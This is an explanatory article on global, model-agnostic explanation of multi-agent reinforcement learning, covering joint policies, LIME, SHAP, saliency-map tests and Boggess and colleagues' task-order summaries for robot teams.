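# Global, model-agnostic explanation of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

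## Teams of learning agents and the kinds of explanation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones, units in a video game or the antennas of a mobile network. After training, their behavior is usually encoded in neural networks that nobody can read directly, and because each agent's choices depend on what the others do, understanding one agent is not enough to understand the team. Research on explanation tries to describe such systems in a way people can use. An explanation is global when it covers behavior across many situations, and model-agnostic when producing it requires no knowledge of the agents' architecture, weights or learning algorithm. Researchers use both terms more loosely than this.

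### One agent, then several

Reinforcement learning in its simplest form has one agent and one environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent aims to maximize its return, the total reward over time, in which later rewards often count for less.

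The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy, $\pi(s)=a$, gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives each action a probability. Many algorithms also learn a value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, an estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. An episode is one complete run, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions.

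*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a small search-and-rescue task that shows what changes when there are several agents. One aerial robot and two ground robots move about a grid that contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the aerial robot and one ground robot, while removing the obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire alone, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. The ground robots are therefore needed for both the rescue and the obstacle, and one that is heading for the victim can't help remove the obstacle. The team's performance depends on which robots work together and when, and watching one robot reveals little about either.

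With several agents, the environment responds to the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents taken together. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the cooperative case, where all agents share a single reward. (In other settings they compete, or do some of each.) An agent often sees only part of the state. What it receives is an observation, and since a single observation may leave out something important, the agent's policy works from a history, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies. When each agent acts on its own history $h_i$, the probability of a joint action is a product:

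$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

Studying the agents separately and then combining the results misses how they coordinate, although the product may suggest otherwise. Suppose each of three agents makes three decisions and receives one of two possible observations between one decision and the next. Counting observations only, an agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, so three tables of seven rows, 21 rows in all, specify everything the agents will ever do. But the team can be in 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 combinations of histories, and coordination depends on which combinations occur and what happens in them. The gap grows exponentially with more agents or longer episodes.

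Systems also differ in what information agents have during training and execution, and Amato sorts them into three types. Under centralized training and execution, one controller has the information of all agents and chooses all their actions. If each of three robots has six possible actions, the controller picks from 6³ = 216 joint actions at every step. Under decentralized training and execution, each agent learns and acts alone. The most common type is centralized training for decentralized execution. The algorithm may use any available information during training, including the other agents' policies and the true state of the environment, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

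This matters for explanation because centralized systems are easier to describe. In the 2022 paper, Boggess and her co-authors define the joint policy as a map from the state of all agents to probabilities over joint actions, as if a single controller could see the whole grid. When each robot acts on a partial view, the order of events can vary more from run to run, since a ground robot may not know that the aerial robot has already found the victim. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) observe in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most explanation methods had focused on centralized systems and so did not handle this uncertainty.

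### Two distinctions and a table

A local explanation accounts for one decision or moment, such as why the aerial robot turned left. A global explanation accounts for behavior across many situations, such as which agent usually rescues the victim and whether that happens before or after the team clears the obstacle. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a state that contributed to an action, as an example of local explanation. Its example of global explanation is a surrogate, a readable model such as a decision tree that imitates the whole policy.

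Explanation methods also differ in what the explainer has to know about the agent. Model-specific methods suit one type of model and rely on its internals or form. Saulières describes model-agnostic methods as treating the agent as a black box and working from its observed behavior or from a surrogate.

Writers often mix in another pair of terms, intrinsic and post-hoc. *TREX* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for agents whose own form people can read, and "post-hoc" for explanations that come after training and leave an opaque agent unchanged. *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) treats "intrinsic" and "model-specific" as synonyms. They are better kept apart, because an explanation that traces a decision through a trained network's weights is both post-hoc and model-specific. Saulières reviewed more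 than 250 papers and reports that the field has no agreed taxonomy.

Scope and access vary independently, and methods exist for each of the four combinations. The team summaries of Boggess and colleagues are global because they report the most probable order in which the robots complete their tasks, and model-agnostic because they can be computed from recorded behavior alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reviews an earlier method that is global but model-specific. That method turns neural-network policies into finite state machines, which are diagrams of a limited number of states with arrows between them. To do this, it adds "quantized bottleneck networks", which compress a network's internal signals into a few discrete values.

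Among local methods, *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (2026) alters the agents' networks to make their decisions interpretable, so the method depends on those networks. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action and only needs to query the policy for its action in a given state.

| | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|
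| **Global** | The most probable order of tasks for a robot team, computed from recorded behavior (Boggess and colleagues) | Finite state machines extracted from a policy network, as described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* |
| **Local** | Nearby states in which one action would stay the same or change (Elashkin and Grumberg) | Agents' networks altered so that users can interpret their decisions (*Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*) |

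### What an account of one moment leaves open

STACHE is a good example of local, model-agnostic explanation because it is exact. For the action that a policy takes in a given state, it computes a robustness region and the minimal counterfactuals. The robustness region contains every state that can be reached from the starting state by changing one variable by one unit at a time, without the action changing at any step. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which the policy takes a different action. The algorithm searches outward from the starting state and queries the policy itself at each new state, so it doesn't need to approximate the policy. However, it requires a deterministic policy, discrete states, and a person to decide how to split the state into variables.

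Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a standard exercise in which a taxi on a grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi and passenger share a cell, the fully trained agent picks the passenger up, and the robustness region holds only three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger is moved one step, the agent drives instead. In another state, where the taxi has to drive south toward the passenger, the region holds 125 states. These sizes make sense because picking up is right in far fewer situations than driving south.

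The definitions in *STACHE* allow for several agents, but both test environments, Taxi and MiniGrid, have only one. Applied to search and rescue, the method could take the moment when the aerial robot flies toward the victim and find the smallest change that would make it do something else. That change might be placing a ground robot one cell farther away. A user would then know that, at that moment, the aerial robot's choice depends on the ground robot's position.

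*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) presents PEIM, a method designed for teams from the start. It is also local and model-agnostic, but it covers a short history, displaying the agents' recent decisions and highlighting the features and actions that mattered. Shawon and colleagues applied it to trained agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, and could identify individual habits such as fleeing and collective ones such as several units firing on the same target. Local evidence can therefore reveal teamwork, but a recent history cannot show whether the units concentrate their fire in most battles or did so only in this one, or what would make them stop.

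The open question about the robots is which of them pair up for which task, in what order, and how often they depart from that pattern. Boggess and colleagues can answer much of this for one trained policy: the aerial robot and the second ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots then remove the obstacle, and the aerial robot fights the fire. Explanations of single moves do not provide that answer, however many there are, without a rule for combining them.

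People tend to infer a bad general rule from explanations of single decisions. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that explanations of separate decisions need not be consistent with one another, yet people may still take each of them to describe behavior in general. Someone who learns that the aerial robot once waited for the second ground robot may well conclude that it always waits for that robot.

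Ruggeri and colleagues take an average instead, which is a better rule. They estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's reward from a given state onward, then average these local estimates over the time steps of several episodes to get a global one. The result covers many situations but does not show when each agent contributes. A ground robot that is indispensable for the obstacle and idle otherwise can have the same average as one that helps a little throughout.

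### Global over states, agents or training time

So far "global" has meant covering many states, but even in that sense the line between global and local is unclear. A robustness region of 125 states covers more than one moment but far less than a whole policy. The same difficulty arises when *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) classifies the explanations in the 2022 robot paper. It classes the team summaries as global, but the system's answers to questions such as when certain agents perform a certain action are harder to classify. They look like local explanations, yet they describe likely paths rather than any particular run.

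Explanations also differ in how many of the agents they cover, which is separate from how many situations they cover. A full rule for the second ground robot ("go to the victim if the aerial robot is near, otherwise to the obstacle") covers every situation that robot will meet, but does not show whether the first ground robot will be waiting at the obstacle. An account of what all three robots did at one moment covers the whole team but is local. Covering the whole team matters because, according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), multi-agent AI systems may have emergent properties that the analysis of individual agents does not explain well, much as studying single birds or traders may not explain a flock or a market.

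The word "local" can confuse readers here because it has two meanings. Amato calls one agent's policy its "local policy" because it depends only on what that agent has seen and done. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) also uses "local" for an agent's state and observations. Readers from the explanation literature will take "local" to mean one decision, but a local policy in Amato's sense covers every history its agent could have. "Per-agent" is therefore a safer term for an account of one agent, with "local" reserved for an account of one moment.

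Most explanations describe a finished policy, but they can also track how a policy changes during training. Elashkin and Grumberg compared Taxi agents at the start, midpoint and end of training. In the pickup state, the untrained agent drove into a wall, and its robustness region was a jumble of nine states. By the midpoint, the region had shrunk to the three sensible ones. In the driving state, the half-trained agent headed the wrong way, and any small change altered its choice. The fully trained agent drove south across the 125 states.

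Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, apply explanation tools to cooperative teams to understand how agents behave during training. They argue that developers who track only the team's reward, as is usual, may miss important facts about this behaviour. Two teams can earn the same reward, for example, even if one divides the work and the other leaves it all to a single agent. If agents keep learning after deployment, a global explanation that covered all states and agents last month may describe a policy they no longer follow.

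### How much access a method needs

"Model-agnostic" sounds like a yes-or-no property. In practice methods under that label need quite different things, and the differences decide who can use them.

The least demanding methods need only recorded trajectories. Boggess and colleagues build their summaries from samples of a state, a joint action and the next state, together with a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no features, such as "victim rescued", that a person has to choose. An explainer can use these records to count how often things happen and in what order, but not to draw reliable conclusions about situations that never came up. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* says users can rely on this system's explanations because they come directly from the module that generates the behavior. That is somewhat generous, since the explanations come from a sample of the module's behavior, which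 can miss a rare failure.

*K-SHAP* (2023) needs even less information, only state-action pairs that are not labelled by agent. It trains one model, the "world-policy", to predict the actions in the pooled data. It then computes how much each state feature contributed to each prediction, and uses these contributions to group the pairs that seem to come from the same policy.

At the next level, the explainer can submit any state to the policy and see which action it returns, which makes "what if" questions possible. STACHE works at this level and can query the policy on states that would never arise in normal operation. But the policy returns only an action, not its outcome. The explainer could learn that the aerial robot would turn away from the victim if its partner were farther away, and still not know whether the rescue would then fail. Queries are also longer for policies that work from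 histories, because the explainer has to supply a plausible history for every agent.

Learning about outcomes requires a simulator that can rerun the system. Ruggeri and colleagues start the environment in a chosen state and play an episode to its end twice with the same random seed, once with a given agent active and once with that agent doing nothing, then calculate the difference in reward. They repeat this with different sets of teammates active. They call the method model-agnostic, which is fair by the usual definition because it never accesses the agents' networks. Yet it requires either full control over the environment, including the ability to reset it to specific states, or a learned model of how the environment behaves, so an outside auditor with only logs could not run it. In one of their tasks, the agents tilt the antennas of a mobile network, and "doing nothing" meant cutting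 an antenna's transmission power to zero, which the agents themselves could not do.

An explainer with access to the agents' value estimates can compare the chosen action with the rejected ones without rerunning anything. But relying on these estimates makes a method less clearly model-agnostic, because not every learning algorithm produces them and, under centralized training for decentralized execution, they may belong to a component that the deployed agents lack.

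More access to a system does not always give better evidence. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their reruns with SQDDPG, a learning algorithm that estimates each agent's Shapley value (its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could be assembled) during training. In a game where three predators chase one prey, they could compute the true values from all eight possible groupings of predators. The reruns came consistently closer to these values, while the learned estimates were only marginally better than random numbers. They attribute this mainly to the estimates being only as good as the training, which makes them least dependable when someone suspects that the agents learned badly. The comparison covered one algorithm in one small, deterministic game, so it justifies caution about learned value estimates but not a general conclusion about them.

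The last level is access to the weights, which lets an explainer trace signals through the network, extract a state machine from it, or change the network and observe the effect. A developer can also train agents that are interpretable by design. But a method made for one architecture may need rebuilding for the next. The order of the levels is also only approximate in practice. A company may have the weights of its rescue robots but no faithful simulator of a collapsed building, so it can inspect every connection in the network but can't rerun the rescue with one robot removed.

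## Why explanation research has centered on supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as patient records with a diagnosis attached. Most well-known explanation tools come from this branch of machine learning. In 2022, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* noted that explanation research had mostly dealt with supervised models and called explainable reinforcement learning "a fairly novel field". Even within that field, most researchers study a single agent rather than a team.

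### How large the gap is

In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) sorted 28 papers by several criteria, including the number of agents. They classified 20 as single-agent and eight as multi-agent.

The count of eight is too high, because at least two of the papers don't explain a trained team. One draws saliency maps for agents that play Atari video games, and it explains one trained player at a time. The other is the only one of the 28 papers whose title mentions multi-agent reinforcement learning, but it uses the agents to explain a supervised deep network that predicts how strongly a drug molecule and a protein bind. The agents make small changes to the molecule and the protein, looking for those that most alter the prediction.

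Saulières's newer survey is much larger and covers papers up to 2024, but the proportion can't be determined from it either. Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, including the one by Krajna and colleagues, and added papers through searches for "reinforcement learning" and words such as "explainable" and "transparent". None of the search terms referred to multiple agents. The survey introduces MARL as one of several extensions of the basic setting.

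More recent authors say the gap persists. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes that most work concerns single agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and cite six papers. In 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* still called explanation for MARL emergent and underexplored. These authors all propose or advocate multi-agent methods, so they have a reason to stress the gap, and none of them counts papers. Still, their judgment fits the 2022 table.

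### What supervised learning offers an explainer

Explaining a supervised model's prediction is a small, well-defined task because each input produces one output. For example, a model might predict a film's rating from its genre, length and cast. Researchers can ask which of the three mattered without considering what happens next, because the prediction doesn't change the film or determine which film the model receives afterwards.

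The explainer also has a fixed, labeled dataset. The dataset shows what normal inputs look like, and the part held back from training shows how often the model is right. Researchers can share datasets and trained models, which lets them try different explanation methods on the same model and data. Poupart and colleagues link the dominance of post-hoc methods in image and language research to those fields' heavy use of pre-trained models.

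The two best-known model-agnostic tools rely on these advantages. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction in three steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing some of its parts, such as words from a text or patches from an image.
2. Ask the model for its prediction on each copy.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

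Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might be a short list showing that sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

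Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that its prediction for one message depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. It had learned this from the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Finding this cause required a fixed dataset to search. To describe a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a varied selection of its individual predictions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) still presents LIME as a tool for images, text and tables.

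SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features of one input as players in a team and the prediction as what the team achieves. It first assigns a value to every subset of features, namely the prediction one would expect if only those features were known. Each feature's score is its Shapley value, here the average change it makes over all orders of adding the features:

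$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose a model of film ratings uses only genre and cast. Its expected rating is 6.0 with nothing known, 7.0 with the genre known, 6.4 with the cast known and 8.0 with both. Genre adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.3. Cast adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.7. The two values add up to 2.0, the full rise from 6.0 to 8.0.

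Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the effects add up to the prediction. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function $v$ as given, and the choice of $v$ affects the result. A common choice is to fill in the unknown features with values from the training data, as if they were independent of the known ones. This is easy with a fixed dataset.

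Law and policy have also drawn attention to single predictions. Krajna and colleagues attribute part of the interest in explanation to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. As they summarize it, people may refuse decisions based solely on automated processing, and those who consent to it can obtain an explanation and challenge the outcome. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also describes users as legally entitled to an explanation. Lawyers have disputed how much explanation the regulation guarantees, but the right concerns a decision about a particular person.

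In the standard example, a counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what to change to get the loan, which is what someone challenging the decision needs. It is harder to say what the equivalent would be for a warehouse where forty robots share the work and no single action decides anything about a person. The GDPR can't have started this research, however, since LIME appeared two years before the regulation took effect.

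### What changes with one agent

LIME and SHAP can also be applied to a reinforcement learning agent, because a policy maps inputs to outputs just as a supervised model does. In one study covered by Krajna and colleagues, researchers trained a network to choose the phases of a traffic light from the number of cars at each detector, then used Shapley values to show which detectors pushed the choice one way or the other. The Shapley values don't show how the chosen phase affects the queues a few minutes later, even though that effect is why the agent learned to choose it.

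The main difference is that in reinforcement learning, the consequences of an action can be delayed. A chess move may only prove useful many moves later, so the reason for it may not be visible in the current position. Krajna and colleagues therefore separate reactive explanations, which use the present moment, from proactive ones, which include expected consequences. If a self-driving car stops, a reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared, and a proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Krajna and colleagues class LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps as reactive.

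In reinforcement learning, there is also more than one thing to explain. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behavior (which action it takes), its outcomes (what reward follows) and its predictions (what reward it expects). They argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents often confused these and that none explained outcomes. Suppose an aerial rescue robot expects a high reward whenever smoke is visible, but flies toward the victim because of a radio signal and then fails because of the wind. The smoke explains its prediction, the signal explains its behavior, and the wind explains its outcome. If an explanation reports only "the important feature", the reader can't tell which of the three that feature explains.

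An agent's data also depend on its policy. Supervised methods usually assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, each action helps determine the next state, so consecutive records are related, and a different policy would produce different records. This affects SHAP because the values $v(S)$ depend on what counts as a normal input. If the explainer takes normal inputs from the agent's own history, retraining the agent can change the explanation of a decision even when the decision stays the same.

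Finally, altered inputs may be states that never occur. LIME has this problem with images too, since photographs don't naturally contain grey patches. But an environment is more restrictive, because its rules determine which states can follow others. According to *RACCER* (2023), methods that look for counterfactual states had kept the criteria of supervised learning, such as changing few features, and only slightly. Moving the aerial robot one cell to the other side of a wall meets both criteria, yet the robot might need ten steps to get there or have no route at all. Even when a route exists, chance events may prevent the agent from completing it. *RACCER* therefore looks for alternatives that the agent can reach with reasonable certainty.

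### A test of saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) provides the best evidence that a tool borrowed from supervised learning can mislead. It examines saliency maps, which researchers had adopted from image classification to explain how agents play video games. One common way to make such a map is to blur or cover a small part of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes.

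Atrey and colleagues first looked through 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behavior, 46 claims in all. Forty of these went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

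They then tested three explanations they had formed by watching the maps. They used versions of the games Breakout and Amidar that let them change the state of the game itself, such as the position of an object, so the altered screens were ones the game could draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. It seemed to depend heavily on location, so the map was not good evidence that the agent had learned what a tunnel is.

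In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide for moving around the board. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score in four ways: resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed and making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did affect its play. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the values was statistically significant, so someone who looked only at the maps couldn't have told which changes would hurt the agent.

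The third explanation was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern people had seen while watching the screen wasn't there.

The experiments covered two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often such explanations fail. Saliency maps had already drawn criticism in image classification. In reinforcement learning, observers may also be tempted to turn a map of one frame into a story about skills and intentions over many frames. The temptation is probably greater with a team. If a map of the aerial robot's inputs highlights a ground robot, an observer may conclude that the two are cooperating. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps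 to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game. Here, that would mean moving the ground robot to see whether the aerial robot changes what it does.

### What several agents add

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions at every step. Explaining why a single agent chose one action over the others means considering four alternatives, while for the team it means considering more than 9.7 million. The problem is somewhat easier if each agent chooses separately from its own observations, because fifty action probabilities then describe all their choices at a given moment. But a question about coordination, such as whether two robots would have gone to the obstacle if a third had stayed behind, still involves combinations of the agents' actions.

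The number of inputs also grows with the number of agents. If a central controller sees four features for each of ten agents, SHAP's formula runs over all subsets of 40 features, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Sampling makes the calculation feasible but introduces some error. The result would still be a list of 40 numbers for one joint action, and few people could work out from it how the agents cooperate.

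Each agent's teammates are also part of its environment, so the environment changes whenever they update their policies. The same action in the same place may succeed early in training and fail later. Anyone explaining training therefore has to separate what an agent has learned from how its teammates have changed. The problem mostly disappears once training ends and all the policies stay fixed. It returns when a developer retrains or replaces one agent, because the others adapted their policies to the old one.

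Partial observation makes explanation difficult even when policies are fixed. A saliency map for one agent can only highlight what that agent observed. If a ground robot drives away from a victim it could not see, the explanation is missing information, which the map cannot highlight. Combining the agents' records doesn't fully solve this. Boggess and colleagues consider teams without a shared clock, in which each agent records only its own tasks and rewards. The records give the order of each agent's tasks but may not show whether one robot put out the fire before or after another reached the victim. An accurate explanation would then be that one task "may" have been necessary for the other.

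Multi-agent systems also make it harder to assign credit for a reward. With one agent, the task is to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward, and a team adds the question of which agent deserves the credit. If ten agents act for 100 steps and receive a single reward at the end, 1,000 individual actions may have contributed to it. Shapley values can divide credit among agents as well as features, but researchers have to decide what it means for an agent to be absent, which is harder than filling in a missing feature value.

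### Documented reasons and plausible ones

Krajna and colleagues attribute the scarcity of explanation papers on reinforcement learning to credit assignment, delayed rewards and data that are not independent. For teams of agents, Boggess and colleagues add uncertainty and limited observation under decentralized execution. Evaluation is another obstacle. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* reports that recent frameworks for judging explanations mainly suit feature scores in static, supervised settings. Researchers who explain teams therefore often have to design their own evaluation as well as the explanation method.

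These sources show that the obstacles exist, but not that they caused the gap, since none of the sources examined why researchers chose their topics. Technical difficulty explains well why borrowed tools work poorly on agents, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few people built new ones, because hard problems also attract researchers.

Differences in demand may also be part of the reason. Banks, hospitals and websites have long used predictive models on large numbers of people, some of whom complain, sue or ask for reasons. Far fewer organizations have deployed teams of learning agents, and the people affected by a warehouse fleet or a set of antennas may never know that it exists. Fewer deployed systems and fewer affected users would mean less pressure from customers, courts and regulators. This is plausible, but none of the literature discussed here has measured it. *Redefining Counterfactual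 Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* offers some indirect support by tying the growing need for explanations to plans for using reinforcement learning in healthcare and driving.

A shortage of shared trained models may also matter. Someone with a new method for explaining image classifiers can download a well-known network and compare results with dozens of earlier papers. MARL researchers share test environments but often train their own teams in them, and two teams trained on the same task can behave differently. This would slow comparison between explanation methods, although there is no direct evidence of how much it has held the field back.

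### Signs that the gap is narrowing

Several methods from 2024 onward were designed for teams from the start rather than adapted from single-agent tools. Examples include the reruns of Ruggeri and colleagues and the battle histories of Shawon and colleagues. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) applies mask-based explanation to agents that work together. In 2026, work on logic rules introduced measures for comparing the policies of agents in a team.

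The 2025 work by Boggess and colleagues is the clearest sign of progress because it directly addresses the decentralized case, with a method designed for partial observation and uncertain order. They tested their summaries and answers to user questions in four environments, with up to 19 tasks and nine agents. The method worked with two learning algorithms, one that trains agents centrally and one that trains them separately. In two user studies, people answered questions about the agents more accurately with the explanations than without them. However, nine agents is still a small number for a warehouse, and a person has to specify which features matter for each question.

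Single-agent research has grown too. Poupart and colleagues say that explainable reinforcement learning is expanding every year and that the first Reinforcement Learning Conference hosted one of the first workshops dedicated to it. The number of methods for teams is clearly rising, but we would need a newer count than the 2022 table to know whether their share of the field is rising too.

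## Summaries of which agents do what, and in what order

Boggess and colleagues have written three papers on how to work out from recorded behavior which agents do which tasks, and in what order. The first two, from 2022 and 2023, treat the team as if one controller could see everything. The third covers agents that each act on a partial view. It appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the final version came out in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

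### From recorded steps to a task chart

In the 2022 method, a person first chooses the predicates. The search-and-rescue example has six. For each of the three tasks, one predicate records whether a robot has detected it and another whether the robot has completed it. A robot can only detect a task from a neighboring cell.

Boggess and colleagues then replace every recorded state with an abstract state, which lists the yes-or-no answers to the six predicates for each of the three robots. These eighteen answers allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but the trained team reached only 63 of them, with 577 transitions between them. Two moments count as the same abstract state if each robot's answers are the same in both, even if the robots stand in different places.

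The method translates the states in every recorded step this way, counts how often each transition occurs and turns the counts into probabilities. If 40 of 50 records lead to the same next state, that transition gets an estimated probability of 0.8. $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ denotes this probability, where $s$ is the abstract state, $a$ the joint action and $s'$ the next abstract state.

The summary comes from the most probable path between the starting state and a state in which the team has finished all its tasks. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, works with sums instead, so the method gives each transition a length:

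$$e(s,a,s')=-\log \mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$$

Logarithms turn products into sums, and the minus sign makes likely transitions short, so the shortest path is also the most probable. For example, transitions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 have lengths of 0.69 and 0.22. Their sum is 0.92 after rounding, which is −log(0.5 × 0.8), or −log 0.4.

The path in the example has eight abstract states. The chart keeps only those in which a robot completes a task:

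| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aerial robot** | Victim | – | Fire |
| **Ground robot 1** | – | Obstacle | – |
| **Ground robot 2** | Victim | Obstacle | – |

Two robots with the same task in the same column worked together. The method infers this from the rewards, assuming that partners finish a shared task at the same step and each receive part of the reward.

### What the likeliest path can hide

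The chart may not describe what the team normally does, because even the most probable path can be rare. A path of eight steps, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, so about five runs in six would depart from it somewhere. For five robots, the reported path length is 24, and even at 0.9 per step the probability would be below 0.1. Many paths can produce the same chart, so the order in the chart may be more common than the path behind it, but the chart comes with no figure for how common that order is.

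Searching for the most probable path also puts slow tasks at a disadvantage. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives a small example. A system goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. At each step after that, it has a 0.5 chance of finishing if it went left, but only a 0.01 chance if it went right. The most probable path on the left has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the most probable path on the right has a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The search picks the left path, although 60% of runs go right, because the right branch's probability is divided among a huge number of paths that differ only in how long they wait.

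The same could happen with robots. Suppose they fight the fire first in 60% of runs, after crossing the grid for about 100 steps in which no predicate changes. In the other 40%, they rescue the victim first, after about two steps. The chart may well show the victim first. Andrés and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping paths that differ only in such loops and adding up their probabilities. For a team summary, one could add up the probabilities of all paths that lead to the same chart, or count the charts in the recorded episodes.

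The meaning of $\mathcal{T}$ also matters, and the 2022 paper doesn't specify it exactly. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, follow the same construction and define $\mathcal{T}$ as the probability of each next state given the current state and joint action. That definition ignores how often the policy chooses the action. Suppose the team heads for the obstacle 95% of the time and reaches it with probability 0.8, and heads for the fire 5% of the time and always reaches it. The obstacle transition then happens in 76% of cases and the fire transition in 5%, but $\mathcal{T}$ is 0.8 for the obstacle and 1.0 for the fire. A search that used only these values of $\mathcal{T}$ would therefore choose the fire.

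*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses a related model in which each edge combines the probability of an action with the probability of its result. A summary of what a team usually does needs this combined probability. If the 2022 charts use the 2023 definition, they show the path on which the chosen actions work most reliably, which isn't necessarily the path the team takes most often.

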